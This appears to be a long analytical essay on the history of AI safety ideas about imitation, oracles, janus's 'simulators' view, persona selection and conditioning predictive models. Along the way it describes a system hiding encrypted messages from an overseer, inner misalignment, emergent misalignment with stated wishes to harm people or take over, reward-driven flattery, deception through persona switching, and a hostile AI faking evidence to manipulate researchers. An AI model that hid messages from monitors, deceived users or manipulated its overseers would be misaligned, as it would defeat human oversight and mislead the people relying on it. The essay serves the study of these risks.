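MIRI approached imitation as an open problem in machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) starts from the difficulty of writing down a complete goal for an AI. It suggests that doing what a trusted human would have done after some time to think might be a safe and useful goal. Its central question is whether anyone can define a measurable score that always improves as the imitation improves. The definition would also have to rule out harmful ways of gathering evidence, such as operating on the person's brain to find out what they would have done.

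The formal version of the problem describes something close to a modern chatbot. A system receives a series of questions in ordinary language and must answer each as one particular person would. It is trained on a large collection of questions that the person has already answered. Taylor and colleagues ask how to train the system so that its answers are statistically guaranteed to be good after some point. Throughout the agenda, they have demanding guarantees in mind, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

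They focus on two training methods. The first is the adversarial method, without Christiano's cooperative demonstrator. A second system tries to distinguish the person's answers from the imitator's, and the imitator learns to fool it. The results can therefore be no better than the second system's ability to detect bad imitations. If that system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong.

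Taylor returned to this weakness in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). The talk's example is a system that learns to draw the kind of picture a person would draw. An imitator smarter than the system checking it could alter the pictures in very unhuman ways too subtle for the checker to notice. Taylor asked whether the checker must be smarter than the imitator, and if so by how much, but left the question open.

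An overseer may miss a hidden message even if it is more intelligent than the system it checks. In an example from the 2016 paper's discussion of human oversight, one system draws cats and another checks the pictures for secret messages. The first could encrypt a message and hide it in the finest details of the image, which would look random anyway. Without the key, even a more intelligent checker could not distinguish the message from random detail.

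The second method uses variational autoencoders. These networks learn to compress examples into compact codes and rebuild them, and can then generate new examples from new codes. Taylor and colleagues found them promising but noted that they can efficiently imitate only "reversible" procedures. Roughly, the network has to work back from a finished answer to the choices that could have produced it. This is hard if, for example, a person multiplied two large primes and reported only the product.

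The paper also discusses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour and had already produced human-level control of model helicopters. The method usually assumes that the person is pursuing a goal more or less competently. The paper objects that real people are often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent and immoral.

The paper leaves open whether imitation could ever handle the hardest work. To imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and building that model could be much harder than training a system to do the engineering directly. MIRI was more pessimistic in its announcement, writing that strict imitation "probably isn't efficiently implementable". Both judgments predate large language models, which learned to write expert-sounding text on many subjects without anyone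 designing a psychological model of a particular expert.

### How accurate would the predictions have to be?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in comments on Arbital. Christiano imagined a safe genie that regularly consults a person, then replaced most of the consultations with predictions of what the person would say. He claimed the new system would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was inaccurate or the original genie would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) mostly agreed, but only if the predictions were "really actually accurate" rather than merely reasonable given the data.

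In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person can see into ten barrels but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls. The AI reasonably predicts "red" again from the earlier answers, but the person can easily see that this is wrong.

In another example, the person would say something important in at least one round out of a hundred. A predictor that leaves it out makes the most likely guess in every round, but over the whole series the omission could be disastrous. The result depends partly on how the system turns probabilities into actions. If it gave the statement a 1% chance in each round and drew at random, as language models usually do, it would make the statement at least once in a hundred rounds about 63% of the time. If it always chose the most likely option, it would never make the statement. Yudkowsky expected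 Christiano to reply that a good predictor would raise the probability as the rounds passed without the statement. He still worried about systems that covered only part of human behaviour, and about slow declines with no final round at which anyone would notice the omission.

Christiano was less worried about such errors because he expected most of them to produce poor work rather than a system acting against its users. He also preferred to turn safety problems into learning problems wherever possible. An AI asked to paint all the cars pink, for instance, would learn from human judgments which side effects to avoid. In their exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky objected that a system might seem to have learned the concept perfectly because the tests resembled its training, then fail in the one situation that mattered.

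A further objection was that a system might develop its own goals while learning to predict or please people. *Approval directed agents* considers a search that tests many possible agents without looking inside them. Christiano wrote that agents that earned high approval in the tests "need not do so in general", just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but did not make them reliable at maximising it. Hubinger and his co-authors later called this kind of problem inner alignment. Christiano proposed training the system's internal decisions on approval as well, so that it would not need a goal even for working out its predictions. But he considered it an open question whether anyone could build an intelligent system this way.

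In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016 about an idealised predictor. They note that most of these arguments involve a subroutine inside the imitator, and they conclude that none of the six succeeds.

### Whom would the system imitate?

The early authors usually had one trusted person in mind, or a person assisted by AI. Hugh oversees the system in Christiano's posts, and Taylor and colleagues describe a corpus of a single person's answers. Their other examples mostly involve skilled workers, such as the jet-engine designer.

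Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, also called imitation "a dominant training paradigm" already in use in machine learning, although researchers rarely described their work that way. Object-recognition systems copied the people who labelled images, translation systems copied translators, and transcription systems copied transcribers. A then-recent program had learned Go by copying expert players. In each case, the system learned to do a defined task that people had already done.

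None of these works proposes training a general system on the world's existing text. Taylor and colleagues come closest with an imagined system that learns to write novels from a corpus of human novels. They use it to illustrate a problem with oversight, which is that the system might plagiarise a book in a way that a human judge would miss. They do not suggest that it would learn anything beyond writing novels. *Approval directed agents* describes a system that can assign a probability to any sentence, which also resembles a language model. Christiano assumes that this system exists, as a "black box that did all of the hard work", and does not discuss how to train it.

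Christiano saw that the supply of data would matter, and noted that there is far more data on what leads to what than on what a particular user approves of. Existing text would have eased the general shortage, but its authors are very different from Hugh. They finished writing before training began, so they cannot change their behaviour to make it easier to copy. Nobody chose them for their good judgment, and some of them were lying or writing as fictional murderers. A system that did only what such authors would do could therefore do many things that its user would not.

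## What does the simulators view take from the oracle and imitation categories, and what does it reject?

*Simulators* starts from the fact that millions of people wrote the text a language model is trained on. A model that has learned to continue so many kinds of text can write in the voice of a saint or a swindler, or produce a weather report, depending on the text that comes before. Janus concluded that none of the existing names for types of AI suited such a system.

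### The simulation objective

In janus's usage, a simulator is any model that learns to predict some parts of its data from others, whether the data are text, pixels or moves in a game. The "simulation objective" is to match the probabilities with which one thing follows another in the data. The better a model does this, the harder it is to tell its generated text from the text it was trained on.

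Janus compared this kind of learning to guessing the laws of physics from a record of past events. Someone who knew the laws could predict what would happen under conditions that had never occurred. Similarly, a model may learn regularities that let it continue passages unlike any in its training data. *Simulators* acknowledges two problems with the comparison. A page of text leaves out most of what led its author to choose the next word, and several sets of regularities may fit the training data equally well but lead to different predictions in unfamiliar cases.

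The strict version of the objective covers only models trained with a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, on every prediction. This excludes generative adversarial networks, which Christiano's repaired form of mimicry uses. The generator in such a network is trained only to produce output that passes for real, so it can avoid whatever is hard to imitate. Janus mentions a network that drew anime characters with their hands out of sight, because hands are hard to draw. A text generator trained this way might steer conversations away from subjects that would expose it as a machine. A language model in pretraining can't avoid the hard parts, because the existing text determines what it has to predict. In this respect a simulator is closer to Christiano's original "copycat", which learned to predict recorded commands, than to the later version.

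Pretraining also scores only a prediction's accuracy, not its effects. Janus argued that pretraining therefore gives a model no incentive to gain power or resist shutdown in order to predict better. This argument is only about what training rewards. A network might still develop goals for other reasons, a question janus left for later posts.

### One prompt, several simulacra

Suppose a user gives a model the opening of a story. An inspector is questioning a gardener about some missing silver while rain drips through the greenhouse roof. The gardener, who took the silver, has just said that he was out in the storm all night looking for a lost dog. To simplify, the model can choose among three continuations, with invented probabilities:

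- The gardener adds more details to his lie (70%).
- The inspector notices that the gardener's boots are dry (20%).
- A pane of glass falls and interrupts them (10%).

The program draws one at random, say the dry boots, adds it to the story and runs the model again. The gardener is now in trouble, so the model gives a confession a higher probability.

The gardener, who wants to hide the theft, and the inspector, who wants to expose it, are both simulacra. So is the rain, although it has no goals. The simulator is the fixed rule that turns the story so far into probabilities for what comes next. This rule does not want the gardener to escape, since it also produced the dry boots that count against him. If the user added a first line saying that the gardener was innocent, the same network would produce a different character.

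This distinction affects how people should test language models. When a student fails an exam, janus argues, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the material, because the same laws govern the student who passes. Likewise, a bad answer shows how a model responds to one prompt, and another prompt may produce a better answer. The comparison is imperfect, as janus admits, because a student's knowledge is in the student, whereas much of what a simulated expert knows is stored in the network.

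Janus generalised the point as the "prediction orthogonality thesis". The older orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. Janus's version holds that, if agents can in principle be predicted, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal. Those agents can be as incompetent as the text requires, but the model's power limits how competent they can be.

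The thesis does not predict how often dangerous characters will appear, which depends on the prompt and the training data. It also assumes the model is inner-aligned. It gives little reason to think the output is safe, because a model that does not choose its outputs for their consequences can still write the plan of a character who cares about consequences.

### How fair is the rejection of the older categories?

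Janus mainly rejected the idea that GPT is an agent. If GPT-3 were an agent that valued accurate prediction, one would expect it to make its future inputs easier to predict, improve itself and resist being switched off. Janus saw no reason in its training to expect any of this. The writer Gwern had said that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus objected that this assumes, without evidence, that there is an agent behind the roles.

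This is a reasonable criticism of Yudkowsky's claim that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It applies much less to Karnofsky, who had argued that software could search for good answers without having goals. Janus also lists Bostrom's four types as agent, oracle, tool and genie, but Bostrom's four were sovereign, oracle, tool and genie. Bostrom did not treat "agent" as a separate type, and in his account an oracle could be an agent or not.

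According to *Simulators*, the idea of an oracle rests on the assumptions that its designers optimise it to answer questions correctly and that each task is complete in itself, with a question and a correct answer. Janus thought machine-learning researchers made the same assumptions when they tested language models on lists of questions.

Janus objects to the first assumption because pretraining rewards realism rather than truth, so a model scores well by predicting a false rumour where the text repeats one. To get true answers, a user has to write a prompt that a true answer is likely to follow, such as a list of questions with correct answers. Even then, the model may not give the best answer it could. Janus quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, who compared the published tests of GPT-3 to measuring an alien's IQ while it was blackout drunk and playing eight games of chess.

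As for the second assumption, a language model's answer can become part of its next question, so the model can carry a process forward for hundreds of pages. Janus thought that people who saw the model as an oracle would ask it for a finished solution, perhaps one from the distant future, even though they would do better to have it simulate the work of finding a solution.

The first assumption fits Armstrong's goal of an oracle that stayed in its box and answered accurately. But Bostrom's definition restricted what an oracle could do and left open how it was trained. The second assumption is less fair to the early authors, because Yudkowsky's experiments with a boxed AI were whole conversations, and Armstrong wanted to reset the oracle after each run in case it was planning across many answers. Their accounts lacked the idea that a system could use its own output as working notes. Christiano's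 HCH comes closer to this idea, since it answers a hard question by asking a series of easier ones.

In a footnote, janus concedes that "a model optimized for an AGI-complete predictive task" may sound like an oracle, but denies that this is what earlier authors meant. A task is AGI-complete if doing it perfectly would require artificial general intelligence (AGI). The table shows which parts of janus's contrast still hold if "oracle" means any system that answers by predicting.

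| Claim about simulators | Compared with an oracle that tries to answer truthfully | Compared with an oracle that is simply a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards realism, not truth | A clear difference | No difference. The model gives its best estimate of which text comes next. |
| The system has no goals of its own | Different from Armstrong's oracle, which has motives | No difference, since Bostrom allowed for an oracle without goals |
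| The system is distinct from the characters in its output | A clear difference | Still important, because a system that predicts a liar need not be lying |
| The output can become the next input | A difference in how people expected to use the system | A difference in use only, since people can run many predictors this way |
| The prompt determines what abilities appear | A clear difference | Still true, because each prompt poses a different prediction problem |

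The distinction between simulator and simulacra is therefore janus's most important addition to the older idea of a predictor. janus's claims about truth and goals mainly distinguish simulators from one kind of oracle.

*Simulators* discusses tools and genies more briefly. It describes a tool as a system optimised for a specific task and, like Karnofsky, gives Google Maps as an example. GPT-3 has no such task, but it fits Karnofsky's wider definition in one respect, because it displays its results and leaves the action to people. Unlike Karnofsky's program, it does not score possible actions and recommend the best one.

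Janus regarded InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) and Codex (which writes computer code) as genies. Janus considered following instructions only one of the many patterns in human text that a simulator could reproduce.

### From one demonstrator to a universe

Janus partly accepted mimicry as a description of GPT. *Simulators* says that "GPT is behavior cloning", but that it clones the behaviour of a universe rather than of one demonstrator. An appendix compares several systems with GPT on six properties, including whether they give probabilities and whether they can generate a process step by step. Behaviour cloning shares all of these properties except the separation between the simulator and what it simulates, because a system that copies one person has only one character.

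Janus gave two reasons why the imitation category falls short, even if it is extended to say that a language model copies many people and the prompt selects one of them. First, words can be combined in so many ways that most useful prompts describe situations no author in the training data wrote about. Second, the prompt grows with every token, so the character can change as the text goes on.

Janus is right that the early safety proposals usually had a single demonstrator in mind, although Christiano also included systems that copied large groups. Cloning a universe gives up the safety that a perfect copy of one trusted person was meant to provide. Janus left the questions of which simulacra people should create and how to control them for later posts.

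Janus also associated mimicry with the assumption that a copy cannot be more capable than its demonstrator. Christiano had recognised this limit and proposed to overcome it by imitating people who had help from AI. Janus's main counterexample was the Decision Transformer, a system that learns from recordings of other systems' actions. Janus believed the system had achieved top results after training on random behaviour. A commenter who had run such experiments reported that, with only random data, it reached 4% of the performance it could reach with expert data. Janus accepted the correction.

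The general argument, which does not depend on that example, is that a model that learns from many people could combine knowledge that no single one of them had. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later defended much of *Simulators*, thought it was hard to get a purely pretrained model to do this. He suggested that the prompt often has to make it seem that the text's writer has the unusual combination of abilities.

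### Is a predictor an imitator?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that "imitator" and "simulator" were both the wrong word. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8,633, 89, 97". The author only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring their product is far beyond any human. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues had used a similar example in 2016 to show what some imitation methods could not learn efficiently.

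*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives several more ordinary examples. Scientists report an experiment's results after running it, but a model has to predict them from the description. A writer may spend an hour on a rap battle, while the model has a fixed number of steps for each token. People don't need to foresee their own mistakes, but a good predictor has to work out which ones they will make. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models that learned it ended up thinking as humans do.

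Several commenters replied that the examples concern the training task, while the title makes a claim about the trained model. Training would reward a model for factoring large numbers, but the model may not learn to do it. Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, that the task leaves room for a model to improve beyond human ability. This reading is compatible with *Simulators*, which also denies that a model can be no more capable than its best demonstrator.

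Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, used Yudkowsky's argument in a critical review of *Simulators*. Habryka thought the central thesis was wrong and had led people to false conclusions, for example that pretrained models could not be aware of their own situation or become superhuman at certain tasks. He compared the models to an actor playing a historical figure. The actor may do thinking that doesn't simulate the character, such as considering the period, noticing which scenes will be difficult, or solving a problem with modern knowledge and then inventing a way for the character to have solved it.

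None of Bostrom's four types described a system that acquired its abilities by predicting text. The programmer and writer Zack Davis accepted that language models are predictors and probably don't work by running a simulation internally. Davis suggested that janus should perhaps have chosen another word, but still thought the post had captured the most surprising development in AI for years. Habryka replied that most of the post's sentences would make no sense without the idea of a simulation that moves forward in time.

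Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, answered that the text does move forward in time. Each new token changes the state of the text, and the model supplies the rule for the change. He thought the mistake was to believe that the network contains a model of the Earth and runs it forward to find the next word. Habryka asked what this added, since one could describe the game-playing program AlphaZero in similar terms. Steiner replied that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, would play the move it rated highest rather than continue in Carlsen's style. He conceded that describing models as simulators was no more accurate than describing them as next-token predictors, but found that it sometimes made larger questions easier to think about.

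Shah's rule of thumb for predicting what a purely pretrained model will write is to work out what kind of real process probably produced the text so far, then ask what that process would produce next. The rule fails for Yudkowsky's list of primes, because the model can't do the factoring. Shah still considered it a good first approximation, but thought that any claim about the network's inner workings based on Janus's post alone was overconfident. Habryka accepted that Shah's version did not lead to the false conclusions he had criticised. Janus defended the post by saying that its claims are mostly obvious and that people who find it controversial have usually misread it.

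### Behaviour and internal mechanism

Two mechanisms can produce the same text. Suppose a model has to predict the answer of a pupil who is adding the numbers from 1 to 100, one at a time. It could simulate the pupil and do all 99 additions. It could also multiply 100 by 101, divide by two and predict 5,050, with a small probability for the pupil's most likely mistakes. Both methods could give the same probabilities, so the output alone would not show which one the model had used.

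The claim about behaviour is that people can often predict a model's output by asking what kind of person or process would have produced the text. The claim about mechanism is that the network represents that person or process and runs it forward. The evidence in *Simulators* supports the first claim. Some of its language suggests the second, such as the statement that training pushes models to "reverse-engineer the (semantic) physics" of their data.

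Other researchers soon stated the stronger claim openly. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) defined a "simulator hypothesis" that a sufficiently optimised text predictor "will simulate the causal processes underlying the text creation". They presented this as an assumption behind their view and didn't test it. As the example of the pupil shows, the hypothesis doesn't follow from accurate prediction, because a model may instead find a shortcut, which for some processes takes much less computation than a simulation.

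The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects similarly to dismissing AI as mere prediction. It argues that at the level where an AI predicts the next token, a human brain predicts the next sensation, so calling either one a predictor explains little about the thinking that produces the prediction.

### Are chat assistants simulated characters?

Janus wrote mainly about models that had only been pretrained. Companies train chat assistants further, so the simulators view might no longer apply to them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that much of it still applies. In their account, a model learns to portray many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say the idea is not new and cite janus and Hubinger.

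Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from cases where training on a narrow task has unexpectedly broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what kind of person would have written the training examples. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program may well be malicious, whereas someone who supplies them on request is only following instructions.

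In the discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, a commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of programmers are malicious, and that they write insecure code half the time while others write it 5% of the time. One insecure sample then raises the probability that its programmer is malicious from 1% to about 9%, though the programmer is still probably careless. One of the paper's authors made the same point in reply, saying that the theory predicts more malicious behaviour than before and that such behaviour was quite rare even in the retrained models. The commenter admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made before the results were known.

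Studies of the networks' internal activity also provide evidence on the claim about mechanism. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of broad misbehaviour. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' internal activity that corresponded to being the Assistant. The direction existed before the models were trained as assistants, and at that stage it seemed to represent helpful human professionals. These results suggest that assistants reuse representations of characters from pretraining, but they do not show that the network simulates a whole mind.

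Other results count against the view that an assistant is still purely a predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. A pure predictor would have no basis for favouring the result the Assistant would like, but the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the side that led to its preferred task, whereas the pretrained model typically gave each side about half the probability.

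Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible explanations. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. The Assistant's preferences might then have leaked into the portrayal of the user. At the other extreme, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for as long as that serves its own goals. In between, the network might have learned a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose it can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the system for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then deceive its users although neither character lied. Janus's distinction between simulator and simulacra would still hold, but studying the characters would not be enough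 to find the deception.

### What does heavy reinforcement learning change?

Janus had already considered this question in the comments on *Simulators*. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities. If the pretrained model gives an answer *x* probability *p*(*x*), the answer's reward is *r*(*x*), and the penalty has weight β, training would ideally give *x* a new probability proportional to *p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β). When β is 1, this has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, so training amounts to conditioning the pretrained model on one piece of evidence. But janus noted that companies used much smaller weights, such as 0.001, which is like counting the same evidence a thousand times.

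Suppose the pretrained model gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward favours flattery by a factor of 1.1. With β at 1, the flattering answer rises to about 11%. With β at 0.001, the factor becomes 1.1 to the power of 1,000, a number with 42 digits, and the model flatters practically every time. Companies stop training well before the model reaches this ideal result, so the formula does not fully describe real assistants, but it does show how a slight preference in the reward can overwhelm what the model learned from text.

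Bereska and Gavves thought that reinforcement learning created an agent on top of the simulator. Marks and colleagues are less sure. Companies mostly reward assistants for behaviour that a helpful person might show, so a network can probably learn it most easily by adapting an existing character. They had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded this stage of training, though they describe this as an intuition. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. They expect that much more reinforcement learning would give networks more opportunity to develop goals outside the Assistant, especially in work that no human has ever done.

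In the discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, a commenter described a third possibility, taken from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, in which training on long, difficult tasks gradually distorts the Assistant itself. The Assistant might interpret "honest" more loosely whenever honesty made a task harder, and might value resources for their own sake because they had often been useful. No separate creature would exist behind the character, but the character would no longer resemble anyone in the training text. A co-author replied that many of the behaviours in the scenario, such as seeking power, could come from either the character or the network behind it, and that there was not yet good evidence to tell which.

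## How much of the plan to predict human researchers was already in earlier work?

The central plan of *Conditioning Predictive Models* is to have a language model predict what capable people would write in a world without powerful AI. Parts of this plan date from the mid-2010s, when Christiano imagined a predictor that reports what a person would conclude with more time, assistants and better computers. Hubinger and colleagues worked out how people might get such predictions from a language model. They also explained why asking for them becomes dangerous when an AI is more likely than a human to be the text's author.

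### Cameras and observations

The plan's conception of a predictor comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In that report's main example, a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the image may look the same as if the diamond had never moved. Someone who chose actions based on the predicted images could therefore bring about an outcome that only looks good. Christiano and colleagues hoped to extract what the model internally represents about the diamond, while Hubinger and colleagues asked what people could safely do with the model if nobody managed that.

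"Conditioning Predictive Models" proposes using a predictive model to obtain useful text rather than to choose actions. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that collects its training data, and the paper calls conditions on what the camera records "observation conditionals". Users can condition the model on a news report that a chip factory has burned down, but not on the fire itself, so the model has to infer what most likely led to the report.

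That inference depends on what other information the model has. In one of the paper's examples, the model receives evidence that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little other information about him, it might infer that he wants to be near his family, but if it also has evidence that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there has been an earthquake.

To obtain research, users could condition the model on a researcher starting a project and ask what the camera would record a year later. The model would have to predict the work done in between. Hubinger and colleagues thought a powerful model would also have to represent the wider world, though probably in less detail for distant events, because what people write depends on their surroundings. A report about a chip factory could therefore change the model's prediction of a research paper.

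### Asking for text from the future

The most ambitious request is for text that nobody has written yet, such as the 2050 contents of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In September 2022, Janus had already criticised requests for finished solutions from the future, so the idea predates the 2023 paper, though this doesn't show where it began. Hubinger and colleagues cite a 2021 post by Daniel Kokotajlo for the idea of running a company by simulating an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. They also cite several 2022 posts on conditioning generative models, by Jermyn and by James Lucassen and Hubinger, so members of the team had been developing the plan in public for months.

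People could have put the same request to one of the older oracles, though one that tried to answer truthfully would have given its own best solution rather than a prediction of what people would write. Bostrom's suggestion of asking an oracle what a sovereign would do is closer to the 2023 plan, because the answer is a prediction of what another mind would decide. But that mind is a powerful AI, which Hubinger's team wanted to avoid predicting.

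Given a page dated 2050, a language model may predict fiction written today instead of text from the future, because it was trained only on text from the past. Hubinger and colleagues tested this informally in early 2023 with versions of GPT-3.5. When they asked for text from a future date, the model tended to use "today" to mean the present. It often labeled newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had labeled the same excerpts authentic with earlier dates. But it could label an article inauthentic with the date 2050 and authentic again with the date 2100. It also labeled a report of snow in New York in July authentic.

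The team tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They had once used a future date to get a more serious attempt at an alignment solution, but removed the example after these trials because they were no longer sure the date had any effect. The trials illustrate the problem in one family of models that companies have long since replaced, but don't show how common it is.

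Developers could train a model on text in chronological order, so that it always had to predict later text from earlier text. They could also label every training document with its date and web address. A user could then ask for a page with a future date from a reliable site. The training labels would have to be genuine, or the model might learn to expect false ones.

Another option is to ask about a "counterfactual present", a world like today's except that research is further ahead. Hubinger and colleagues preferred neither option. The future may contain more hostile AIs, but a great breakthrough is more suspicious in the counterfactual present because it is less likely to have happened already.

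### When is an AI the likelier author?

An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly been played by a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expected the same change in research. As AI systems improve, a predictive model asked for outstanding work becomes more likely to predict what an AI would write.

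One of their trials suggested that this had already begun with ordinary articles. They gave GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote several bland paragraphs before adding that "an AI writer" had written the article. When they asked for the author at the start, it gave the name Sophia. Fine-tuning this version to follow instructions may have made it more likely to mention AI. The team also got different text when they repeated the trial later.

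The team's main worry was that the model would predict a hostile superintelligence that publishes a supposed solution to the alignment problem in order to manipulate its readers. Predicting a bland AI writer does little harm. The predictor would not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since it would be unwise to follow the advice of even a human researcher who tried as hard as possible to write what such an AI would write. The training data would not have to include any text by a hostile AI either, because the model would only need to give some probability to such an AI existing.

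The paper makes this argument mostly in words, but it is easy to put into numbers. Let *m* be the probability, before conditioning, that a hostile AI exists and can fake the evidence in the prompt. Let *h* be the probability that humans would produce that evidence if there were no such AI. If the AI would always fake it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the AI is behind the evidence:

*m* / (*m* + *h*(1 − *m*))

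The table uses an invented value of one in a million for *m*.

| Chance that humans would produce the evidence (*h*) | Chance that a hostile AI is behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 91% |

A request can be unlikely and still fairly safe, as long as it is much more likely than the hostile AI. To keep the risk below 1%, *h* has to be about a hundred times *m*. If the hostile AI would fake this particular evidence only 1% of the time, the risk in the fourth row falls from 50% to about 1%. But *m* and *h* are the model's own probabilities, which its users may not know.

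This makes the plan least useful when hostile AIs are likely, which is when people need it most. The model may then predict the AIs' work, and its output would give that work to people in the present. Predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely anyway.

### The proposed remedies

Most of the remedies try to make a human author more likely relative to an AI author. For example, users could ask only about the next few months, which leaves little time for anyone to build a hostile AI. But humans are also less likely to solve a hard problem in that time, so *h* falls too.

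Users could instead condition on events that slow AI progress, such as a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 10% chance of a new hostile AI, and a 1% chance that humans solve the problem if there isn't one. A predicted solution then has about a 92% chance of coming from the AI. Now suppose users add reports of a disaster that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and would prevent anyone from building such an AI. The chance of the disaster followed by a human solution is one in 100,000. If there is a one in a million chance that a hostile AI already exists and can fake the reports, the chance that the solution comes from an AI falls to about 9%.

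The disaster helps a great deal in this example, but adding a second condition with a one in 1,000 chance would raise the risk to 99%, because the AI that already exists could fake those reports as well. Hubinger and colleagues therefore described the probability that such an AI already exists as a floor, meaning that users can't safely ask for anything less likely.

Developers could lower the minimum probability that the model assigns to a hostile AI by training it only on older text and asking it about the period between the end of its data and the present. That minimum would then depend on how likely a hostile AI would have seemed at the earlier date. But the model would have less data to learn from, and users could not ask it about the future. Developers could also train on everything and ask about an altered past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. However, the model would know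 that no such war took place, and might treat the request as fiction or as a sign that someone had tampered with the evidence.

Hubinger and colleagues considered several other remedies:

- Users could condition on the main AI companies adopting a safe method of building AI. They would first need a good idea of what that method was.
- Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learned never to predict any. Even a small amount of missed text could spoil this, and a hostile AI could manipulate people into writing what it wanted.
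- Users could accept only mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The team thought this would exclude almost everything people want from a powerful AI, and that showing the output to people might still be dangerous.
- Users could ask the model how to condition it. They would still need a reason to believe that the answer was a prediction of human advice.

They also considered dividing a research problem into parts and predicting each part separately. If humans have a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding at each part, the risk in the table is 0.1% for each run. But if users feed the first result into the second run as work that has suddenly appeared, the second prediction has to account for both results. If the chances are independent, the probability that humans succeed at both parts is one in a million, and the risk rises to 50%. This is a problem for Christiano's HCH, in which each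 copy of a person relies on the answers of other copies.

Separate runs avoid that problem but give the model more chances to predict a hostile AI. If the risk is 0.1% in each of 1,000 independent runs, the chance of this happening at least once is 63%. The total risk stays at 0.1% if the model's predictions already reflect whether such AIs are behind all of the results or none, and only its users are uncertain.

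The last remedy is to ask for less. An overambitious request makes the model more likely to predict text by an AI author, and gains nothing if the model can't do the work. Users could try conditions in order from most to least likely, measure the quality of the results and stop when it no longer improves. By this standard, the heading the team tried on GPT-3.5, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", is a bad request until a model can produce such a solution.

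All these methods stop working at the limit of human ability. Hubinger and colleagues put that limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could do in about five years under perfect conditions. Anything beyond that implies an AI author, whatever else the prompt contains. They hoped that predictions below the limit would help people align the next generation of models. A more modest use was to predict a single researcher who was always well rested and in a good mood. A long run of someone's best days could be valuable even if no single day's work was superhuman.

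### Predicted researchers and imitated researchers

The 2023 paper calls imitation learning "one very related approach". It says the two methods have similar safety benefits, since both aim to produce only what safe humans would produce. It objects that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to outperform the people it learned from. A predictive model might, because the prompt can describe a more capable person than any in its data.

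This objection applies to Christiano's "copycat", but much less to his approval-directed systems or to the kind of imitation Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues had in mind. Both already involved predicting what a person would decide with more time to think. Christiano, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues assumed that the system would predict the chosen person, so they did not have to ask who else might have written the answer.

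Nobody can assume this of a language model, which learns from millions of authors. The danger of getting an AI instead of a researcher therefore comes from how people train and prompt language models, and Hubinger's team could have identified it without any older safety proposal. The hope of obtaining an improved person's judgment was much less specific to language models and was already well known in the field.

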